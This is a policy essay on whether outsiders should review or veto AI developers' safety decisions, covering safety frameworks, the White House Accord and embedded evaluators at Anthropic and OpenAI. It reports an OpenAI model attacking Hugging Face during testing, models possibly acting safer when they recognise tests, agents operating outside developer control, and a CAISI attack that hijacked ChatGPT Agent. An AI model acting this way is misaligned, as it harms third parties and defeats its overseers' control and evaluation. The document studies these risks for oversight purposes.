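# Whether outside parties should hold review or veto power over AI developers' safety decisions

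## Which decisions are at issue and how much power an outsider can hold

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the large ones do so under a safety framework, a published policy that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the steps it must take when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, eleven other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

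The company that writes a safety policy also applies it, and a company that has spent heavily on a model stands to lose money if it finds the model too dangerous to sell. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that the risks fall on everybody, and that society does not let food producers or drug makers be the sole judges of their own products. Proposals to bring in outsiders range from asking an expert's opinion to letting a government forbid a release. The word "oversight" covers all of them, so two people who agree that AI companies need more of it can want quite different things.

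### The decisions

A developer working under a framework makes at least seven kinds of decision.

1. It sets a threshold, the level of capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic (2026) revised its own threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.
2. It finds that a model has or has not crossed the threshold (a threshold determination). In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, the company placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had made the opposite finding in February about Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.
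3. It judges whether the safeguards suffice: filters on dangerous requests, monitoring of users, protection of the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run elsewhere). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may count it in a model's favour that a rival's public model already has the same capability and weaker protection.
4. It deploys the model internally, to its own staff and automated agents. OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra in August 2026 until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.
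5. It releases the model externally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate protections for research, for internal use and for this last stage.
6. It continues or stops a training run. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold that same August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that his company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, in a post that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces.
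7. It amends the framework. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The rewrite of February 2026 largely dropped that commitment, a change that a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board attacked in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026).

Power over one of these decisions may be worth little without power over another. Before OpenAI tightened its controls, one of its models attacked the software platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task in the company's own testing. Power over releases does not cover such testing. Developers can also change the thresholds they test models against. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two that the company had updated since its previous report. The changes may well be improvements, but a developer that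 can change a threshold does not need to persuade an outsider that a model falls below it. Newman and colleagues want outsiders to help set the thresholds as well as test models against them.

### Who makes them today

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own safety leaders reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can approve a deployment or request more tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before deployment, while those at the Critical level also need them during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

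These arrangements are changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed the gravest risks and divided its tasks among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian article relaying Financial Times reporting.

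Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function. High-risk internal deployments need the same approval when the danger comes from the model's own conduct or from its use to speed up AI research. For misuse, including biological weapons, the company requires a finding that deployment safeguards are sufficient, but only before external release. Outsiders take part "where required or appropriate". The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, fairly called the governance section thin, since it is only one paragraph long.

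Anthropic also decides for itself whether a threshold has been met, and it publishes Risk Reports that set out the dangers it sees in its models. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has rules for external review of those reports. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request such a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, but neither power lets it reverse a finding. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause development when the policy does not require a pause, but this gives nobody else a right to insist on one.

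Developers may keep a second document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to satisfy California's transparency act and the European code of practice, while OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a compliance framework. According to a criticism by Nathan Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If that is right, an outside body that could enforce only the legal document would be enforcing the weaker one.

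### Independence, access and authority

Arguments about outside oversight tend to conflate the overseer's independence, access, and authority. Independence depends on who appoints the outsider, who pays, and who can end the engagement. Access is what the outsider can see, which might be a finished report, the raw test results, or the model with its safeguards switched off. Authority determines what happens to a decision when the outsider disagrees with it.

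An outsider can have extensive access to a developer's work without having any power over its decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi complains that companies have so far granted less access than promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Even full access would leave every decision with the people who make it now.

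Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from its social networks, is in nearly the opposite position. Meta chose many of the board's first members and remains the only contributor to the trust that funds it. Yet the company must follow the board's rulings on individual cases, though not its general recommendations.

### Eight degrees of authority

An invented case helps distinguish the degrees of authority. A developer plans to release a model in two weeks. A model reaches the developer's biological-weapons threshold, which resembles Google DeepMind's, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. In the developer's trial, novices who planned laboratory work with the model did little better than novices with a search engine, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold. An outside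 reviewer repeats part of the trial with better prompts and tools, gets much stronger answers, and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. Ordinary safeguards are enough for a model below the threshold, but if the reviewer is right, the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable), and the developer cannot have those ready in two weeks.

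Disputes like this can arise in good faith, because tests may fail to show everything a model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated what the model could do.

The weakest degree of power is *consultation*, in which the developer asks for an outside reviewer's opinion but doesn't have to follow it. The developer can release on schedule despite the reviewer's objections, and neither organisation has to make the disagreement public.

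If the reviewer has *access and a right to publish*, the developer still decides, but customers, journalists and legislators can compare the reviewer's conclusion with the developer's. The effect depends largely on when the reviewer can publish and whether the developer holds a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the reviewer's report. A finding published a month after release with the test results blacked out puts little pressure on the developer.

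*A duty to answer in writing* requires the developer to explain why the stronger answers do not put the model over the threshold. A court or regulator can read the explanation later if something goes wrong. The developer may still release the model on the day it files its answer. Meta's board has a softer version of this for its recommendations, in which a committee tracks how the company responds and publishes an assessment.

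The *power to appoint or remove directors* gives an outsider a say in who sits on the board, but not in any particular decision. Anthropic's trust holds this power, while OpenAI's safety committee is part of the board. In the invented case, the reviewer cannot stop the release, and two weeks is too short to change the board. The reviewer can influence the release only if executives, knowing it can replace the directors above them, choose to postpone it.

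With *certification that others require*, the pressure comes from third parties. If the reviewer refuses a certificate, the developer can still legally release the model, but an insurer might refuse to cover it, a health service might refuse to buy it, or the developer might lose a legal protection reserved for certified models. The reviewer's power therefore depends on those third parties. If few customers care about the certificate, the developer can accept losing those few.

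*A temporary hold* binds the developer directly, for a limited time. For example, the release might stop for thirty days while both sides repeat the trial with the better prompts. If the new results don't settle the matter, the developer can release the model on day thirty-one. A hold gives both sides time to gather evidence, so it is of little use when thirty days is too short to gather any. Lawmakers can also write an automatic delay into the rules. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successors.

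*A veto* has no end date, so the model stays unreleased until the reviewer changes its mind or an appeal body overrules it. The reviewer's power depends heavily on which decision the veto covers. If it covers only the finding that the model is below the threshold, a veto forces the developer to treat the model as dangerous, but the developer may still release it with the stronger safeguards that its own framework prescribes. If the veto covers the release itself, the reviewer can block the model even with those safeguards. The default rule for when the reviewer misses its deadline matters about as much. An understaffed reviewer can do little more than delay a model if release then proceeds, but a reviewer can block a model by doing nothing if release has to wait for its decision.

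*Power to order a withdrawal* applies to models already in use. If the reviewer gets its stronger results a month after release, it can make the developer switch the model off, even if the developer disputes the evidence and many customers rely on the model. Governments have begun to act near this end of the scale, as the United States did with its order against two Claude models in June 2026. A withdrawal cannot undo what users have already learned from a model, or recall copies of the weights if the developer has published them.

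This ranking is rough, because an outsider who can replace most of a board may eventually have more control than one who can delay a release for a month. The power to withhold a certificate that every large customer demands is also close to a veto.

### Five positions

Some people would leave the final decision with the developer, arguing that it knows the model best and can act fastest. Others want outsiders to examine the evidence and publish what they find, but not to hold a veto. A third option is to place the outsider's power inside the company, through trusts or directors with a duty to the public. A fourth is to give the checks to an industry body or to private verifiers licensed by the government. The fifth is to give a government the power to block a model.

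Some proposals combine these. Amodei's outline for legislation includes embedded evaluators and, according to Common Dreams, government authority to block models that testers find unsafe. A contributor to Just Security wants an oversight body with binding powers that is independent of both companies and governments.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a second decision-maker would decide better, how damaging the delay would be, and whether an outsider can examine a model closely without spreading the secrets that make it dangerous. It is also unclear whether enough people understand these systems and do not depend on the developers for a living. A veto might make developers less candid, since an outsider could cite a frank internal memorandum as grounds for refusal. If a model does harm after an outsider has approved it, courts or lawmakers have to decide whether the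 approval reduces what the developer owes the victims, and to whom the outsider answers.

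## The case for leaving the final decision with the developer

Most people who want developers to make the final decision don't object to outsiders examining the evidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wants more of them, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026). The dispute is over who decides when an evaluator and the company disagree. On this view, the company should decide and be held accountable afterwards for the result.

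### Who holds the view

In September 2026, days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move only as fast as it can train its models safely (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He was arguing against a coordinated slowdown, but his reasons also apply to an outside veto. He said people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so a lab that neglects alignment (making a system's behaviour match what people want from it) "will fall behind" (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). He also said a company whose system does harm faces "significant liability". His example was Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking its competitors to do the same.

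The commercial incentive works best for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting its owner's files, because those faults will lose the developer buyers. It works less well when a model helps somebody break into a hospital's network, since the model may be doing exactly what its buyer wanted and the hospital isn't a customer. For harms of that kind, Zuckerberg's argument has to rely on liability.

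Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument that same month. He said that safety is an engineering matter rather than a legal one, that companies should not release products they lack confidence in, and that the market will hold them accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to the developers, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding a slowdown.

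The Trump administration shares much of this view. After a White House lunch with technology executives on 29 September, Donald Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to the Associated Press' earlier version of that story (2026). The same day, the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its enforcement against misuse of AI. Under its founding memorandum, the task force is also to advise on proposals that promote innovation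 "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

In practice the government has been less consistent. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed an order in June letting federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer volunteers. That same month his administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, a step the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. Developers therefore keep the final decision only as long as the government approves of what they decide.

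The administration's preference will matter for some time, even though the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 Senate votes, and the Democrats will have 56. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

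### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration put its approach in writing at the September lunch, in a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Elon Musk for xAI, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch.

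Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
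2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

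The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. For now the Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. It also does not define who counts as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish an audit.

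Making the Accord compulsory as it stands would still leave the decision with the company. In the earlier invented case, an outside reviewer finds that a model has crossed a biological-weapons threshold and the developer finds that it has not. If the developer had hired her as its auditor under the Accord, she would assess whether the company's controls work as intended. They may well do so, since the staff ran the trial, recorded the results and installed the filters that the company prescribes for a model below the threshold. Her disagreement about the threshold falls largely outside that assessment. If she raises it anyway, it goes to a committee of the developer's own directors, and the Accord does not require them to postpone the release. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) relays remarks to the BBC by Kimberlee Weatherall,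 a law professor at the University of Sydney, who objected that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. So a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they stressed that standards for the audits still need work, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported.

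### The people who built the model know it best

Making a good decision about a model requires understanding it, and the developer's staff have watched the model through months of training. They know which prompts bring out its abilities, which safeguards failed in earlier versions and which odd results turned out to be faults in the test. Much of this never appears in a report. An outsider with two weeks and only documents to work from will miss some of it, and may then block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. If safety is a matter of engineering, as Huang claims, engineers who know the system should make the decision.

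The most direct reply is that knowing a model well does not make someone impartial about it. National Law Review accepts that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, but holds that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. Developers' knowledge also has limits. For example, OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face during a test.

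An outsider can also acquire much of the developer's knowledge. The argument is strong against a reviewer who sees only a finished report, but much weaker against an evaluator who has spent months inside the company. Its strength then depends on whether enough such evaluators exist and can stay independent.

### One decision-maker who cannot pass the blame

If a company alone decides to release a model, everybody knows whom to hold responsible when the model does harm. If the company also needs a second body's consent, each can come to rely on the other, and the two together may take less care than the company would alone. The developer's safety staff, short of time, might test less thoroughly because they expect the reviewer to catch what they miss. The reviewer might approve the release because it assumes the developer has tested far more than any outsider could. After an accident, the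 developer can point to the approval, and the reviewer can point to the data the developer supplied.

This reasoning fits the administration's language. Its new Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body that coordinates AI policy, warned developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Zuckerberg's appeal to liability also depends on similar reasoning, since the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less if it can shift the blame to whoever approved the release.

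But a legislature could require an outside reviewer's consent before a release and still hold the developer fully responsible for what follows. That would keep the developer from using the approval as an excuse after an accident. It would only partly prevent carelessness beforehand, because staff may still relax when they know that somebody else will check.

The argument also depends on the single decision-maker answering for its decisions. The Accord attaches no consequences to a breach. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability", along with regulation and a change in the race between developers. Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst harms that the safety frameworks describe could cost far more.

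### Rules that would freeze immature tests

Nobody has a settled way yet to measure whether a model is dangerous. Developers revise their thresholds and tests from one report to the next, while legislatures may take years to amend a statute. If a law in early 2024 had required developers to pass the evaluations Anthropic was then using, it would have locked in some tests that lacked chain-of-thought prompting, a weakness the company disclosed that October. Developers might then have had less reason to build better tests.

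National Law Review similarly warns that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the Accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom innovation needs. He includes innovation in safety and security, according to Rugaber and colleagues, and a rigid rule could slow that too.

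The objection is strongest against tests written into statute. A body with a veto could use the best methods available at the time, and a law could specify who decides and what they may see while leaving the choice of tests open. National Law Review suggests a similar approach that sets minimum requirements for governance and leaves technical details to companies and independent evaluators.

Immature measurement can even be a reason to seek a second opinion. Who interprets a test matters more when the result is ambiguous, and at present that person works for the company that wants to sell the model. But a reviewer who is free to change its tests is also harder to predict, so a developer could spend a year preparing for one standard and then be judged by another.

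### Rivals who face no veto

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, and an outside body with power over that developer alone blocks its new model for four months. The competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime. The public then faces the same danger from a company that no outside body has reviewed, and the first developer has lost revenue that might have funded safety research. This is an argument against a veto only if the lead is worth having, the delay is long enough to lose it, and the competitor is no more careful than the developer it overtakes.

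In Washington, the rival is usually China. Trump describes AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". According to Newsday, he postponed signing an earlier version of the June order because he feared it could reduce America's technological lead. Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI* (2026) reports that Huang also believes too much regulation could weaken the United States against China.

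All of this counts against a veto on one firm, but not against a veto on every firm. If all developers had to pass the same review, each would be delayed and their relative positions would change little, though large companies might handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Developers would have trouble arranging this among themselves because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so a common rule would probably have to come from government. Anthropic has asked for permission to cooperate with competitors on slowing some kinds of development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while calling for new rules, though he named no company.

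An American law could cover every model sold in the United States, but it could not stop a Chinese laboratory from training one. The concern about losing ground to foreign rivals therefore remains, and its weight depends on the size of the American lead and on which decision the veto covers. Trump says that the United States is ahead "by a lot". If so, a delay of some weeks would not erase the lead. A veto over external release would also let the developer continue its research, so it would reduce revenue before it slowed technical progress, whereas a veto over training runs would slow progress directly. Speed also protects a lead only if rivals cannot copy the models, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American ones.

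An international rule would answer the argument more completely, but there is little sign of one. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in New York for "a single set of global principles and standards", but Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any pre-emptive regulation, according to MercoPress. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said he saw no reason to go much further, "because we're leading".

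The rivalry argument also conflicts with Zuckerberg's. He holds that competition rewards the careful lab, and that Meta could delay Muse for months on its own. If that is generally true, waiting for a reviewer should not ruin a lab. But if a delay of a few months gives a rival the lead, labs have a strong incentive not to delay, and their own restraint is a weak safeguard. A defender of developer control could reply that some delays are profitable and others are not. Customers may reward a company for months spent making an agent reliable, but not for months spent reducing a danger to strangers. In that case, the market helps least when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

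### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy so that its pledge to pause would no longer apply if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, because the new condition is about competitors.

Those who would leave the decision with developers can read Anthropic's change as a company learning from experience. Anthropic had promised more than most developers, and it came to think that stopping alone while others continued was a mistake. An outside body with a veto over Anthropic alone could force it to stop anyway, and the company would have no way to reverse that decision.

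People who want outsiders to have power over these decisions draw the opposite lesson. The company made a promise, decided for itself when the promise had become too burdensome, and rewrote it, and nobody outside had the power to block the change. They conclude that competition makes a developer's own commitments insufficient.

Both readings fit what happened. The episode is good evidence that a duty to pause is hard to sustain when it binds only one company, probably whether the company or an outsider enforces it. It is much weaker evidence about a duty that binds every company, which nobody has tried. It also counts against Zuckerberg's claim that every lab already has the incentive to go as slowly as safety requires.

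Developers have held back since then without an outsider forcing them to. Anthropic delayed its next training run, according to Amodei, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC the next day. These costly choices count in favour of trusting developers. But a veto matters when a company has decided to go ahead, and in both cases the company itself had concluded that it should wait.

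## The case for outside review without a veto

Under review without a veto, outsiders would see nearly everything a developer knows about a model's dangers and would publish their conclusions, but the developer would still make the final decision. Supporters hope that a developer might reconsider its decision to release a model if it knows the outsiders are about to publish their opinion of it.

Anthropic has defended this approach by saying that it cannot publish all of its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore offers outside evaluators deep access, and in return they share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic wants these evaluators to have expertise (including the skill to notice when a test has failed because a model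 is only pretending to be aligned), independence from the company, access that extends to how it trained its models, and freedom to publish, but it does not list power over its decisions.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangers early. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, whereas evaluators inside Anthropic can only write about what they find.

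### How publication could change a decision

Suppose the reviewer in the invented case, who found that a model had crossed a biological-weapons threshold, publishes her finding a week before the planned release. Although she has no power over the developer, people who do could then act on her finding.

Customers can refuse to buy, but few hospitals could judge a reviewer's finding for themselves, so somebody has to turn it into a condition of purchase. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to buy only from developers with explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to read the reviewer's report.

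Investors can withhold money, though they may interpret a finding differently from a safety researcher. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, while the company was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is worrying if the company is losing its ability to control the models, but some investors may have seen it as good news.

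Employees who already have doubts can cite the reviewer when they object, or leave. Regulators and courts can use the reviewer's findings as evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a reviewer published a warning about a danger before a release, a plaintiff can more easily show that the developer knew about it.

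Most of these pressures are slow. A lawsuit may take years, and a developer that expects to earn a lot in a model's first months could decide to put up with all these pressures. Review can also work faster and more quietly, when an outsider finds a fault and the developer fixes it.

### Voluntary government testing

Government testers have mostly worked without a veto. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its biological, cyber and software skills and compared it with three other models, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported. The upgraded Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also tried jailbreaks, prompts that get around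 a model's safeguards, and got answers the safeguards should have blocked, which they said was consistent with earlier research on AI systems. The American institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release, which left the companies to decide what to do with the results.

CAISI's testing of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 had a more definite effect. The agent operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers had early access to it and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two security flaws and at first thought no attacker could exploit them. Then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other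 websites. OpenAI says such collaborations have helped it resolve vulnerabilities quickly.

So an outsider without formal power can get a product changed. But fixing a security flaw is a small burden for a company compared with postponing a release, and OpenAI wanted the flaws fixed as much as CAISI did. The example is little evidence of what happens when the two disagree.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

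METR has examined a developer's reasoning more closely. Anthropic writes a report arguing that a particular risk from its models is low, and METR checks the argument. For its first review, in October 2025, METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning serious harm caused by the model's own misaligned actions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of the supporting claims weak. The model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public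 had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

A second review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model internally. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own tests of the model.

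Both reviews seem to have affected what Anthropic wrote. METR expected the company to revise each report and prepared a second version of each review to match. The reviews could not have affected the release, because the model was already public when METR finished them.

The May review is also a good argument against giving the reviewer a veto. METR thought the model was safe in this respect but that Anthropic had argued for its safety badly. A published review can express both opinions. A body that could only approve or refuse would have had to either block a model it considered safe or accept an argument it considered inadequate. A temporary hold would partly solve this, since the reviewer could use it to demand a better argument.

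Reviewers can also examine how a developer uses its models internally, which a veto over releases would not cover. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns the risk of "rogue deployment", in which such agents operate outside the developer's control.

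### The September pledges and the Anthropic agreement

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly had less access, and sometimes little freedom to publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a version without safeguards and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report. That summer, METR and the safety group Redwood Research each put one researcher inside OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of agents, which OpenAI said it had repaired, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

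On 12 September Amodei called for embedded evaluators at the leading developers as the first step in his plan to slow the industry down, and he committed Anthropic to having them. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies,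 but Clubic reported that Anthropic will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. CNA mentioned no end date for the arrangement.

METR reaches its own conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. The arrangement does not oblige Anthropic to act on METR's conclusions.

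METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working on an agreement under which Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate models, attack them as an adversary would and assess whether they behave as intended.

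The invented case depends on a biological-weapons threshold. A reviewer working under SecureBio's terms who thought a model had crossed that threshold would need the developer's permission to tell the public. Because the developer could block publication, the reviewer couldn't use it to put pressure on the developer. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

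### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who build them, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of the announcement (he is the commentator who publishes as thezvi). Apollo will examine four claims:

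1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. It can study code, training data and the results of training runs, and question intermediate versions of the models. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and it may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

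METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will choose its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

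Goodfire, whose researchers study the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little to judge OpenAI by.

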